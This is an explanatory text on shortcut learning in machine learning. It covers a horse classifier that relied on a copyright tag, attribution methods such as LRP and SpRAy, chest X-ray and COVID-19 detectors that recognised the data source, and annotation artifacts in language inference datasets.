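The classifier first converted each photograph to greyscale and shrank it so that neither side was longer than 480 pixels. It then computed SIFT (scale-invariant feature transform) descriptors for tens of thousands of small, overlapping squares. For each descriptor, it divided the square into a 4-by-4 grid and recorded how strongly the brightness changed in each of eight directions within each cell, which gave 128 numbers. It then scaled these numbers so that the descriptor, as a vector, had a fixed length.

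Like the Laplacian filter in the tank example, the descriptor stays the same when a constant is added to every pixel. Unlike that filter, it also stays the same when the contrast doubles, because it is divided by its length. If a descriptor had only two numbers, 30 and 40, its length would be √(30² + 40²) = 50, and dividing by it would give 0.6 and 0.8. Doubling the contrast would give 60 and 80, which also become 0.6 and 0.8. An edge can move slightly within a cell without changing the descriptor much.

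SIFT descriptors still capture printed text, because letters consist of sharp edges in particular directions, which the descriptors record. The tag also looks nearly the same in every picture, whereas horses differ in pose, size and viewpoint. Ignoring brightness and contrast helps a classifier recognise the tag, because its letters produce similar descriptors on light and dark ground. Some versions of SIFT rotate each square to a standard orientation. This one did not, but the tag was always upright.

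### From descriptors to a decision

A photograph yields about 69,000 descriptors on average, and the classifier has to summarise them in a list of fixed length. After reducing each descriptor from 128 numbers to 80, the program fits a *Gaussian mixture model* to the descriptors from the training pictures. This model describes them as 256 overlapping clusters, each with an average, a spread and a weight, which is the share of descriptors the cluster accounts for. Researchers call the clusters a visual vocabulary. One cluster might contain descriptors of grass, for example, and another descriptors of the corners of letters.

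The Fisher vector records how a picture's descriptors differ from this vocabulary. Take one number l from a descriptor, and a cluster with weight w, average m and spread s. The mixture model also gives the probability g that the descriptor belongs to that cluster. The program computes three quantities:

(g − w)/√w

g·(l − m)/(s·√w)

g·((l − m)²/s² − 1)/√(2w)

The three quantities measure whether the cluster is more common than usual, whether its descriptors lie above or below the average, and whether they are more spread out. With w = 0.25, m = 2, s = 1, l = 4 and g = 0.8, the quantities equal 1.1, 3.2 and about 3.4. The program averages each quantity over all the descriptors in an area. The first applies to the whole descriptor and the other two to each of its 80 numbers, so each cluster gives 161 values and all 256 clusters give 41,216.

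The program does this separately for eight areas (the whole picture, three strips and four quarters), which produces a list of about 330,000 numbers. A *linear support vector machine* then multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds the results to get a score for "horse". The rule is as simple as logistic regression, but nobody could check 330,000 weights for unnamed quantities one by one.

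The division into areas probably made the tag easier to use. A few hundred descriptors of text would count for little if averaged over a whole photograph, but they make up a larger share of the lower left quarter, and the classifier can give text in that quarter its own weights. Lapuschkin and colleagues suggest that this division makes the classifier more likely to rely on whichever areas correlate best with the label. The program also replaces each value with its square root before classification, keeping the sign, which may have helped too. Values of 0.01 and 0.64 become 0.1 and 0.8, so a small amount of text counts for more relative to everything else.

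### Tracing the score back to the pixels

The researchers found the tag with *layer-wise relevance propagation* (LRP), a method for computing attribution maps. It starts from the classifier's score and divides it among the units of the layer below in proportion to what each contributed. It repeats this layer by layer until every pixel has a share, called its relevance. If unit i has value x_i and is connected to unit j by weight w_ij, its contribution is z_ij = x_i·w_ij, and its relevance is

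R_i = Σ_j (z_ij / Σ_k z_kj)·R_j

where the inner sum covers all the units that feed into j.

Suppose a small network has one input for the tag, with a value of 1, and one for the horse, with a value of 2. Hidden unit A multiplies the tag input by 3 and the horse input by 0.5, then adds the results to get 3 + 1 = 4. Hidden unit B uses only the horse input and has a value of 2. The score is 2·A + B = 8 + 2 = 10.

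Working backwards, A has a relevance of 8 and B a relevance of 2. The tag contributed 3 of the 4 that A received, so it gets three-quarters of A's relevance, or 6, and the horse gets the other 2. The horse also gets all of B's relevance. The tag ends up with 6 and the horse with 4, which add up to the score of 10.

Without the tag, A would be 1 and the score would be 4, a drop of 6. This equals the tag's relevance, but the two don't always match. Suppose A also subtracts 3 from its sum and outputs zero if the result is negative. With the tag, A is now 1, the score is 4, and the tag's relevance is 1.5. Without it, A is 0 and the score is 2, a drop of 2. Relevance divides up the score the picture received, so measuring the effect of removing something requires a separate test.

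Lapuschkin and colleagues applied LRP to Fisher vectors by dividing the score among the 330,000 numbers, then among the descriptors, and then spreading each descriptor's relevance evenly over its square. The heatmaps were blurry, but on the tagged horse pictures most of the relevance was clearly in the bottom left corner. When the researchers removed the tag from a picture, that relevance disappeared.

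The researchers also tested whether the maps reflected the classifier's behaviour in general. They replaced a picture's descriptors, highest relevance first, with random ones drawn from the mixture model. The score fell faster than when they replaced descriptors in random order.

The same maps showed that the classifier recognised boats mainly by water in the lower part of the picture. Boats below the horizon received negative relevance, because they covered the water. The classifier labelled a picture of a shipwreck on land as "aeroplane".

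To measure how much a classifier used the surroundings, the researchers divided the average positive relevance per pixel outside the object by the average inside it. For boats, the ratio was 1.08 for the Fisher vector classifier and 0.28 for the network. For horses, it was 0.40 and 0.28. The Fisher vector classifier's ratio was lower for horses than for birds, presumably because the tag covered few pixels and was missing from most of the horse pictures. An average over a class can therefore hide a shortcut that decides how individual pictures are classified.

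### Why the network ignored the tag

On the same horse pictures, the network's heatmaps highlighted the horse and rider instead of the tag. This does not show that learned features resist the shortcut better than hand-engineered ones, because the comparison does not isolate the effect of the features.

The network had already learned to distinguish the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, which include "zebra" and "sorrel", a reddish-brown horse, so it could recognise horse-like animals before it saw any PASCAL pictures. The Fisher vector classifier was trained only on the PASCAL pictures. Lapuschkin and colleagues consider the network's earlier training a main reason for the difference, along with the division into areas.

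Other differences also favoured the network. Its developers adapted it on the 2012 edition of PASCAL VOC, while the Fisher vector classifier was trained on the 2007 edition. The one-fifth figure is for the 2007 pictures, and if tagged horses were rarer in the 2012 edition, the network had less opportunity to learn the shortcut. The network also received smaller pictures, no more than 256 pixels on the longest side, in which small print is harder to read. Its training set included mirror images, with the tag reversed and in the opposite corner. Testing whether the type of classifier matters would require training both on the same pictures, with the network starting from random weights.

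Pretraining did not protect the network from every shortcut. The network needed square pictures, so its developers padded the shorter sides by repeating the border pixels. In aeroplane pictures, this usually added strips of plain blue sky, which the network learned to treat as evidence of an aeroplane. Changing the padding strongly affected its output. The smears in Pomerleau's shifted road pictures had created a similar shortcut. Models trained without labels have comparable faults.

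### From single pictures to recurring strategies

Lapuschkin and colleagues missed the padding when they inspected the network's heatmaps for all 20 classes by eye. They later found it with *spectral relevance analysis* (SpRAy), which groups the heatmaps of a class so that a person only has to look at a few examples from each group.

The program shrinks every heatmap to the same size, 20 by 20 in this study, and links each one to those most similar to it. It records the links in a table W, with a 1 for each linked pair and a 0 for every other pair. It then computes L = D − W, where D is a table with each heatmap's number of links on the diagonal and 0 everywhere else. The eigenvalues of L show how many groups the heatmaps form. If the groups are completely separate, the number of zero eigenvalues equals the number of groups.

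If four heatmaps are linked in two separate pairs, the eigenvalues are 0, 0, 2 and 2. Real groups are rarely separated this cleanly. If a weak link of strength 0.1 joins the two pairs, the eigenvalues become 0, about 0.1, 2 and about 2.1. Only one is exactly zero, but the jump after the second still indicates two groups. The program finds these jumps and uses the matching eigenvectors to assign heatmaps to groups.

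For the Fisher vector classifier's horse pictures, this produced four groups:

- pictures in which it used the horse and rider
- pictures in which it used hurdles and other riding equipment
- upright pictures in which it used the tag
- wide pictures in which it used the tag

Grouping the photographs themselves did not separate the tagged ones from the rest, because the tag is a tiny part of each picture. The network's heatmaps for horses did not form separate groups either.

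A person still has to look at the groups and judge which strategies are acceptable. The method also depends on where the relevance falls, so a cue that appears in a different place in each picture would be harder to find. If a classifier used the same shortcut on every picture of a class, there might be only one group.

In *Finding and Removing Clever Hans*, Anders, Weber and colleagues (2020) extended SpRAy to ImageNet, where the original method would have required a lot of manual work. They also proposed two ways to stop a network from using a known cue. One is data augmentation, which means adding the cue to training pictures of every class and then continuing to train the network. For the horse tag, this would mean pasting it onto pictures of boats, sheep and cars too.

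The other method leaves the network's weights almost unchanged. The researchers train a linear classifier to tell pictures with the cue from pictures without it, using the network's internal activity. The classifier's weights give a direction that represents the cue, and a layer added to the network suppresses activity along that direction. This resembles removing the asthma term from the pneumonia model, except that the researchers first have to estimate which part to remove. If the estimated direction also carries information about horses, suppressing it removes that information too.

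Anders and colleagues report that their methods substantially reduce the use of such cues. They are more sceptical about penalising a network during training for high relevance on unwanted areas. Other researchers have shown that one can change a network's attribution maps almost arbitrarily without changing its predictions, so a map that shows no relevance on the cue does not guarantee that the network has stopped using it.

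### What a highlighted tag can prove

The horse tag became a standard example of what attribution maps can do, but later experiments cast doubt on their usefulness for finding unknown cues. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) trained models on pictures to which they had added cues. Attribution maps and two other kinds of explanation were ineffective at revealing a cue the user didn't already know about, especially one that was not a visible object, such as a blurred background. Attribution maps also sometimes suggested that a model used a cue when it did not. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) gives a more favorable assessment of some methods and proposes a common measure for comparing them.

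Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, challenged the conclusion people had drawn from the horse tag. They trained small convolutional networks on each of three versions of a dataset of 4,800 cat pictures and 4,800 dog pictures. In the first version, 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats had a translucent watermark, so the watermark was spuriously correlated with the dog class. In the second, half of each class had the watermark, and in the third, none of the pictures did.

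The networks trained on data with the spurious correlation learned a shortcut. Their AUC was 0.92 on test pictures with the same correlation but only 0.79 when the watermark was equally common in both classes. Networks trained on the balanced data scored about 0.89 on both test sets.

Attribution maps were a poor guide to whether a network used the watermark as a shortcut. All five attribution methods, including two versions of LRP, gave pixels in the watermark roughly twice the average relevance, whichever data the network had been trained on. The presence of the watermark in a test picture explained 45% to 67% of the variation in this measure, while whether the training data had been correlated or balanced explained only 2% to 3%. A simple edge filter, which does not use the network, also highlighted the watermark.

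A network can have a legitimate reason to use a watermark that doesn't predict the class, because the mark brightens the fur beneath it and the network may have to detect the mark to correct for this. Clark and colleagues call such an input a suppressor. Removing the network's ability to detect it could make the network worse. However, this cannot be the whole reason the watermark stood out, because it also stood out for networks that had never seen one in training.

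The researchers then repeated the experiment with the brightness scale reversed, so that 1 meant dark and 0 meant bright. The networks performed about as well as before, but one version of LRP now gave the watermarked area less relevance than it would have had without the watermark.

The formula for relevance helps explain this. A pixel's contribution is its value times a weight, so a pixel with a value of zero gets no relevance under the basic rule. If the tag's input in the example above is instead 0 when the tag is present and 1 when it is absent, a network can make the same predictions by multiplying this input by −3 instead of 3 and adding 3 to A. With the tag present, A is again 4 and the score is again 10. But the tag now contributes 0, so its relevance falls from 6 to 0 and the horse gets all 10, even though removing the tag still lowers the score to 4.

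Clark and colleagues' results do not overturn the original finding about the horse tag. Clark and colleagues tested small networks rather than a Fisher vector classifier, and they ignored the sign of the relevance, which distinguishes evidence for a dog from evidence against one. More importantly, tests that do not depend on LRP showed that cutting out the tag and pasting it onto the car changed the Fisher vector classifier's answers. Visibility alone also does not easily explain why the tag stood out for that classifier but not for the deep network, although the two received pictures of different sizes and the researchers used different versions of LRP for them.

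The criticism does undermine the use of a heatmap alone as proof. Clark and colleagues also object to checking a heatmap by removing the parts it marks as most relevant and seeing whether the model's score falls, because removing a suppressor would lower the score too. A heatmap can still suggest what to cut out or paste in, as it did for the horse tag. Pasting the tag onto a photograph of a car gives stronger evidence of a shortcut, because the photograph still doesn't show a horse.

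Some researchers still rely on heatmaps. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026), which appeared two months after Clark and colleagues' paper, uses LRP to show that a classifier of smiling and non-smiling faces has learned to use a watermark. A useful control would be to train the same classifier with the watermark equally common in both classes and check whether the heatmaps still highlight it.

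## Chest X-rays: recognising the hospital instead of the disease

Chest X-rays often contain a mark like the copyright tag on the horse photographs. Technicians place a small metal token in a corner of the image to show the patient's left or right side, and the tokens differ between hospitals. If one hospital has far more cases of a disease than another, a network can use the token to recognise the hospital and predict the disease without using any information from the lungs.

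In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) used 158,323 X-rays from three American sources to train and test networks that detect pneumonia. They tested the networks both inside and outside the hospitals that had supplied the training data.

| Source | X-rays | Patients | Average age | X-rays with pneumonia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
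| National Institutes of Health (NIH) | 112,120 | 30,805 | 46.9 | 1.2% |
| Mount Sinai Hospital | 42,396 | 12,904 | 63.2 | 34.2% |
| Indiana University network | 3,807 | 3,683 | 49.6 | 1.0% |

Mount Sinai's high pneumonia rate has two likely causes. Most of its X-rays came from portable machines, which staff use for patients too unstable to travel to the radiology department. The researchers also labelled its X-rays more liberally, counting a case as positive even when the radiologist's report mentioned pneumonia only as a possibility.

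The researchers started from networks pretrained on ImageNet. They scored the networks by AUC, the same measure as for the pneumonia-risk models.

| Training data | NIH test | Mount Sinai test | Indiana test | NIH and Mount Sinai pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.725 | 0.773 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.756 | 0.862 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.815 | 0.931 |

The networks trained only on X-rays from NIH or only on X-rays from Mount Sinai did significantly worse at the other hospital. Their scores in Indiana were not significantly lower than at the hospital they were trained on, but only 39 X-rays from Indiana showed pneumonia, so the test could easily have missed a real drop.

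The network trained on both hospitals scored 0.931 on their pooled X-rays, but only 0.733 and 0.805 on the two hospitals separately. It was hardly better on Mount Sinai's X-rays than the network trained only on those, and slightly worse on NIH's than the network trained only there.

### How a hospital's disease rate becomes a high score

Zech and colleagues also tried a rule that ignores the picture and ranks every Mount Sinai X-ray above every NIH one. Its AUC on the pooled test set was 0.861. Applying each hospital's overall pneumonia rate to its test X-rays gives approximate counts that show why:

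| Test X-rays | With pneumonia | Without pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Mount Sinai | 2,872 | 5,516 |
| NIH | 266 | 21,796 |

The AUC is the share of pairs, each made up of one X-ray with pneumonia and one without, that the rule ranks correctly, with ties counting as half. In 73% of pairs, the X-ray with pneumonia comes from Mount Sinai and the other from NIH, so the rule ranks them correctly. In about 2%, the hospitals are reversed and the rule ranks them incorrectly. In the remaining 25%, both X-rays come from the same hospital, so they tie. The AUC is therefore about 0.73 + 0.25/2, or 0.86.

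Suppose a model follows this rule between hospitals but ranks X-rays within each hospital as well as the jointly trained network did. The pairs that the rule alone left tied then contribute about 0.20 instead of 0.126, and the AUC rises to 0.929, almost exactly the network's 0.931. The network's pooled score is therefore about what one would expect from a mediocre pneumonia detector that could also identify each X-ray's hospital.

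The match does not prove that the network worked this way. The network trained only on Mount Sinai X-rays scored 0.862 on the pooled set, though its training data included no NIH X-rays to compare them with. It may have learned signs of severe illness, or of a portable machine, that were rarer at NIH.

The jointly trained network also had the highest score in Indiana, at 0.815, so pooling the data did not visibly harm its performance there. However, the pooled test made the network look much better than it was.

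### Recognising the hospital and the department

Zech and colleagues tested whether X-rays show which hospital they came from by training another network to identify the hospital. It was right for 22,050 of 22,062 NIH test X-rays, 8,386 of 8,388 from Mount Sinai, and 737 of 771 from Indiana.

The metal tokens strongly influenced the network's answers, but it could identify the hospital without them. The researchers divided its final layer into a 7 by 7 grid of regions and calculated an answer from each region alone. On 100 NIH X-rays, an average of 35.7 of the 49 regions identified the hospital with at least 95% certainty. Differences in equipment, processing or image compression could leave traces throughout an image.

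The problem would remain even if a network were trained at a single hospital. A network distinguished portable X-rays taken on Mount Sinai's wards from those taken in its emergency department without error on 6,254 test pictures. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1%) than in the emergency department (32.8%). The two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and the hospital stored the emergency department's pictures with the brightness inverted, so that air looked white. The researchers noticed this only when they looked through the pictures by hand.

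### Varying the disease rates on purpose

The hospitals differed in patient age, illness and labelling as well as disease rate, so the first comparison could not isolate the effect of the rate. Zech and colleagues therefore selected five groups of 20,000 patients, each drawn equally from the two hospitals. Every group had an overall pneumonia rate of 5%, with equal rates for men and women, but the share of cases from each hospital varied between groups.

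| Rate at Mount Sinai | Rate at NIH | AUC at both hospitals | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

When the training hospitals had equal rates of pneumonia, the network did about as well in Indiana as it did at those hospitals. As the rates moved apart, its score rose at the training hospitals and fell in Indiana. This happened whichever hospital had more pneumonia, so the sicker appearance of Mount Sinai's patients cannot explain it.

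The gap between inside and outside scores was statistically significant in all four unequal groups. The decline within the Indiana column is less certain, because with 39 cases each score has a margin of error of nearly 0.1. The experiment clearly shows that the hospital cue inflates the inside score, but gives weaker evidence that it makes the network perform worse at other hospitals.

### COVID-19 detectors with two sources of data

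Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, researchers building systems to detect the disease from chest X-rays had few images of patients who had it. Many took their positive examples from one collection and their negative ones from another, so any consistent difference between the collections predicted the diagnosis perfectly. The University of Washington's Allen School (2021), where a team investigated such systems, calls this "worst-case confounding".

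Unlike in the two-input example, the source of an X-ray in these collections always indicates its label, so nothing in the training data penalises a detector for using the source.

DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) reproduced this arrangement in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*. Their first dataset combined the 112,120 NIH X-rays, as negatives, with 408 positive ones that other researchers had gathered from websites and from figures in scientific papers. Their second dataset, meant to be fairer, took its 96,270 negative and 1,596 positive X-rays from the same region of Spain, but the negatives came from one hospital and the positives from several, and the two collections covered different periods.

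DeGrave and colleagues trained detectors on each of two X-ray datasets. The detectors had an AUC above 0.99 on held-out X-rays from the dataset they were trained on, but only 0.76 and 0.70 on the other dataset. The researchers describe this as losing about half of the predictive performance, which makes sense if performance is measured from 0.5, the AUC of random guessing. Choosing both collections from one region had not prevented the drop.

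They also tested other explanations. Simpler models had the same gap, so the size of the network was not the cause. They then checked whether the gap arose because X-rays published in papers show unusually clear signs of disease, while many of the Spanish patients had tested positive in a laboratory without visible signs. The gap remained when they counted a Spanish X-ray as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19. *Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks* (Ben Ahmed, Goldgof and colleagues, 2021) likewise reports high accuracy on X-rays from sources used in training and poor accuracy on those from new sources.

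### Text markers and shoulders

Attribution maps for the detectors sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also highlighted the side markers, arrows left over from publications, the corners of the picture, the diaphragm and the outline of the heart. Radiologists do not routinely use these other areas to look for COVID-19.

Because such maps can mislead, DeGrave and colleagues also used generated images. They trained one network to make negative X-rays look positive, another to do the reverse, and two more to tell the results from real X-rays. They penalised the first two networks when converting an X-ray and then converting it back failed to restore the original, which pushed those networks to change only what distinguishes the two groups.

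The networks made the lungs cloudier when adding COVID-19 to a picture and clearer when removing it, which makes medical sense. But they also added or removed markers and changed the brightness of the borders. The detectors usually assigned a converted picture to its new group, so the changes together affected the detectors' decisions, but this result doesn't show which changes were responsible.

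The researchers then swapped the side markers between a positive and a negative X-ray by hand and measured the change in the predicted log odds, the same scale as the scores in the pneumonia model. The negative X-ray's score rose from −13.86 to −0.01, raising the predicted probability from about one in a million to nearly 50%. The positive X-ray's score fell from 10.00 to 4.37, which is still a probability of almost 99%. As a control, they also swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. Swapping the markers had a significantly larger effect.

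The patients' shoulders also tended to appear higher in positive X-rays, and the detector used their position as a cue. Moving the shoulders of a negative X-ray into the top corners raised its score by about 6.5, though the detector still gave a probability below 1% and the diagnosis did not change.

Some cues may also work at new hospitals. Networks trained to recognise a patient's sex, or the direction in which the X-rays passed through the body, had AUCs of about 0.95 or higher on both datasets. If COVID-19 is more common among men at two hospitals, a detector could use sex as a cue at both. So part of the remaining AUC of 0.70 to 0.76 may come from shortcuts, and DeGrave and colleagues warn that testing on outside data alone may not reveal them.

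These detectors probably did not harm many patients, because doctors mostly diagnosed COVID-19 with laboratory tests. The Allen School reports that at least one detector, COVID-Net, reached several hospitals, though possibly only for research.

### Cropping, masking and equalising brightness

Cropping the borders is an easy way to remove most side markers, but the grid experiment suggests that it would not hide the hospital. The outer ring of a 7-by-7 grid has 24 regions, so even if all of them identified the hospital, nearly 12 inner regions must have done so too, on average. But the prediction for each region depends partly on pixels outside it, so some of this information may have come from the border. Training the hospital recogniser on cropped X-rays would be a stricter test.

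A stronger measure is to find the lungs and black out everything else. This removes the shoulders and the markers, but the shape of the remaining area still shows how the patient was positioned, and any differences in brightness and sharpness inside the lungs remain.

Bassi and Attux trained one network to outline the lungs and another to classify them as normal, COVID-19 or other pneumonia. *Impact of Lung Segmentation on the Diagnosis and Explanation of COVID-19* reports that the second network's attribution maps highlighted areas that radiologists considered potentially important, but that there was still a bias from the databases. Masking had directed the network to the lungs but had not removed the differences between the databases.

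Equalising brightness deals with a different set of cues. A common method replaces each pixel's value with its rank in the picture, so that dark and bright pictures end up with the same range of values. This would not correct the inverted pictures at Mount Sinai, because inversion reverses the ranks. For example, pixels with values of 10, 20 and 60 have ranks of 1, 2 and 3. Inverting them on a scale from 0 to 255 gives values of 245, 235 and 195, which have ranks of 3, 2 and 1. An engineer can undo the inversion, but only after noticing it.

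Equalising the contrast of X-rays leaves another cue, sharpness, in place. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes networks that test for one suspected cue at a time, much as the bias-only model does for silence. In COVIDx, an open collection of COVID-19 X-rays, these networks could tell positive from negative pictures by sharpness and by contrast. The same tests found neither cue in three collections that medical professionals had assembled.

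Developers can check for such differences before training. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* describes AutoQC, a free program that standardises X-rays, summarises a collection and selects pictures for a person to review. It might have drawn attention to the inverted pictures earlier, but someone would still have to decide which differences matter.

### Matching patients across hospitals

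Matching selects patients so that the hospital no longer predicts the disease. It leaves the X-rays unchanged, including the hospitals' tokens and other traces. A model trained on the group with a 5% pneumonia rate at both hospitals had an AUC of 0.739 on X-rays from those hospitals and 0.732 on X-rays from elsewhere, so the gap almost disappeared.

Although the gap was small, the matched network scored 0.732 in Indiana, lower than the 0.815 of the network trained on all the NIH and Mount Sinai data. This does not show that matching made the network worse, because the margins of error overlap and the two training sets differed in size and disease rate. But discarding patients to balance a dataset also removes examples of the disease, and a smaller gap does not necessarily mean a better detector.

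Matching disease rates also works only for the groups that someone thinks to match. Even if the rates were equal at NIH and Mount Sinai, a network could still use the difference between Mount Sinai's wards and its emergency department to predict disease.

Matching was impossible with the early COVID-19 collections because one source had only positive patients and the other had only negative ones. DeGrave and colleagues point out that this also rules out a popular family of methods that train a network to ignore the source. If each source has only one diagnosis, a network that discards all information about the source also discards all information about the diagnosis.

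The remedy is to collect different data. In Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, DeGrave and Janizek advise that every institution in a study supply both positive and negative cases. Janizek adds that changing the network's architecture did little to the results, while changing the data had a large effect.

### Large models and edited X-rays

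Newer models learn from far larger collections and predict many diseases at once. Because sick patients often have several diseases, a network could take another shortcut by raising its estimate for every disease whenever a patient looks ill.

Cooke, Jung and colleagues (2025) tested for shortcut learning in *RoentMod* by editing X-rays. Their program starts from a normal X-ray and a short description, such as "left upper lobe mass", and adds that condition while trying to preserve the rest of the picture. Two readers judged 93% of 800 edited X-rays realistic. The program added the requested condition in 89% to 99% of cases for the six conditions used in the main tests.

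The researchers applied the edits to four pretrained models. For each disease, they measured how far the prediction moved up or down in the model's ranking of the whole collection. Adding one disease changed the predictions for all the others in every model, even for pairs such as fluid in the lungs and a hernia.

One of the models, Google's ElixrB, was trained on more than 650,000 X-rays from India and Illinois, as well as a public collection from Boston. Adding an unrelated condition raised its predictions for pneumonia or fluid in the lungs by 58 to 75 percentile points. Ark+, which was trained on six public datasets, was the least affected overall, but adding a lung mass still raised its predictions for the other conditions by 20 to 58 points.

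These figures probably exaggerate the shortcut for some diseases, because the editing program sometimes added more than one disease. When asked to add fluid in the lungs, it also produced an enlarged heart in 92% of cases. For the other conditions, it did so in 35% to 50%. A model that reports an enlarged heart in these pictures may therefore be right. The pictures may also contain changes that a network can detect but people cannot see.

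Cooke and colleagues next trained a network on 65,315 real NIH X-rays and 136,000 synthetic ones. The edits sometimes added a second disease, so the researchers used the readers' estimates as labels. For example, a picture with added fluid received a label of about 0.92 for an enlarged heart instead of 0 or 1. The new network responded much less to unrelated diseases, but it now tended to underestimate a disease when another was present, because the researchers had requested only one disease per edit.

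Compared with an existing network trained only on real NIH X-rays, its AUC improved most on NIH's own data. The gains were smaller at a hospital in Spain that had supplied none of the training data:

| Condition | NIH: real only | NIH: real and synthetic | Spain: real only | Spain: real and synthetic | Spain: Ark+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fluid in the lungs | 0.77 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.88 |
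| Pneumonia | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.88 |
| Hernia | 0.88 | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.91 | 0.87 |
| Lung mass | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.94 |

Part of the improvement may come from the many extra examples of rare conditions that the synthetic X-rays supplied, rather than from removing the shortcut. Only 268 of the 64,628 NIH X-rays in the study showed fluid in the lungs, and only 191 showed a hernia. A useful control would add the same number of synthetic X-rays without making several edited versions of the same picture.

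Ark+ did better in Spain on three of these four conditions despite its shortcut, and it had not trained on the Spanish data either. Larger and more varied training data therefore seem to help at new hospitals even when they don't remove the shortcut. None of these tests measured whether the models recognised the hospital.

### Testing at other hospitals

Zech and colleagues recommend testing networks on data from a varied group of outside hospitals, and then in actual use. Performance does not always drop sharply on outside data. *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology* reviews six studies of CT and MRI scans, including one in which a network distinguished COVID-19, influenza and normal chest scans with an AUC of 0.91 on internal data and 0.90 on external data.

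A classifier's performance can also change within one hospital. Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, tested a COVID-19 classifier on two sets of X-rays from one institution. Its AUC was 0.76 on the set it had been developed with and 0.67 on the other, which included patients from almost a year later. The drop alone does not show that the classifier had used a shortcut, since the disease, its treatment and the mix of patients could all have changed.

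Tests at other hospitals are least useful when those hospitals share the practice that creates the cue. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a tube into the chest, and the tube is easier to see on an X-ray than the collapse. As with the asthma patients, the data then reflect the treatment as well as the disease. A network that relies on the tube could pass at every hospital that uses them, but miss newly arrived emergency patients who don't have one yet. A tester would need X-rays taken before treatment to expose the fault.

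## Language models: answering from word overlap, sentence form and answer length

The way people produce a dataset can leave traces in sentences, as it can in X-rays. In *natural language inference*, a program reads two sentences, called the premise and the hypothesis, and must decide whether the premise implies the hypothesis (entailment), rules it out (contradiction) or does neither (neutral). The core feature is the relation between the two sentences' meanings, so researchers have used the task to measure how well programs understand language.

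Much of this work uses the datasets SNLI, with about 549,000 training pairs, and MNLI, with about 393,000. SNLI's premises come from photo captions, and MNLI's from a wider range of texts. Paid workers recruited online read each premise and wrote one hypothesis for each label. In one SNLI premise, a woman selling bamboo sticks talks to two men on a loading dock. The entailed hypothesis is that at least three people are on the dock. The neutral one is that the woman is supporting her family, and the contradiction is that she is not taking any money.

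### Guessing the label without the premise

Deciding whether one sentence implies another should require reading both. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple text classifier on only the second sentence, the hypothesis. It chose the right label for 67% of SNLI's test pairs and 52% to 54% of MNLI's, compared with about 35% for always giving the most common label. In the same year, Poliak and colleagues found similar cues to the label in several inference datasets.

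The cues came from the habits of workers writing quickly. The easiest way to contradict a sentence is to negate it, so "nobody", "no", "never" and "nothing" came to signal contradiction. For an entailed hypothesis, workers replaced a specific word with a more general one, such as "dog" with "animal" or "guitar" with "instrument". For a neutral hypothesis, they often added a reason or a purpose. Gururangan and colleagues suspect that SNLI's instructions encouraged some of this. The instructions included an example about two dogs running through a field, with an entailed hypothesis about animals outdoors and a neutral one about puppies running to catch a stick.

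Hypothesis length was also a cue in SNLI. Half of the hypotheses with at least twelve words were neutral, and about half of those with five or fewer were entailments. Workers seem to have written many entailments by deleting words from the premise. Of the entailed hypotheses, 8.8% contained only words from the premise, compared with 0.2% of the others.

A network that reads both sentences can still use these cues. Gururangan and colleagues divided the test pairs into easy ones, which the hypothesis-only classifier got right, and hard ones, which it got wrong. The best of the three networks they tested scored 93.4% on the easy SNLI pairs and 72.7% on the hard ones, so its overall score of 86.5% overstated its ability at inference. The network was clearly using the premise too, since it got most of the hard pairs right. The hard pairs may also be difficult for other reasons, so the gap between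 the two scores doesn't measure the shortcut exactly.

### Three rules about shared words

Other cues depend on both sentences. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, suspected that networks trained on MNLI had learned to answer "entailment" whenever the hypothesis reused the premise's words. They described three versions of this rule, each a special case of the one before:

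| Rule | Premise | Hypothesis that the rule wrongly accepts |
|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap: every word of the hypothesis is in the premise | The doctor was paid by the actor. | The doctor paid the actor. |
| Subsequence: the hypothesis is an unbroken stretch of the premise | The doctor near the actor danced. | The actor danced. |
| Constituent: the hypothesis is a complete grammatical unit of the premise | If the artist slept, the actor ran. | The artist slept. |

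These rules work well on MNLI. McCoy and colleagues counted 2,158 pairs in its training set that support the lexical overlap rule and 261 that contradict it. The rule is right for 89% of the pairs it applies to, almost the same as the 90% for the cue in the two-input model. Of the 261 exceptions, 133 have a negation in the premise but not in the hypothesis, so a network can handle those with a second shortcut about negation and still keep the overlap rule.

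The team built a shifted test called HANS by writing thirty sentence templates and generating 1,000 pairs from each. Every hypothesis uses only words from its premise, but only half of the pairs are entailments. A network that follows the rules will therefore score 100% on the entailments and 0% on the other pairs.

BERT, a language model pretrained on a large amount of text, was the strongest network tested. After further training on MNLI, it scored 84% on MNLI's own test. On HANS, it recognised at least 95% of the true entailments of each kind. On the non-entailments, which make up the other half of HANS, it scored 16% for lexical overlap, 4% for subsequences and 16% for constituents, where guessing between the two answers would give 50%. Three networks without pretraining scored 11% or less on each kind of non-entailment.

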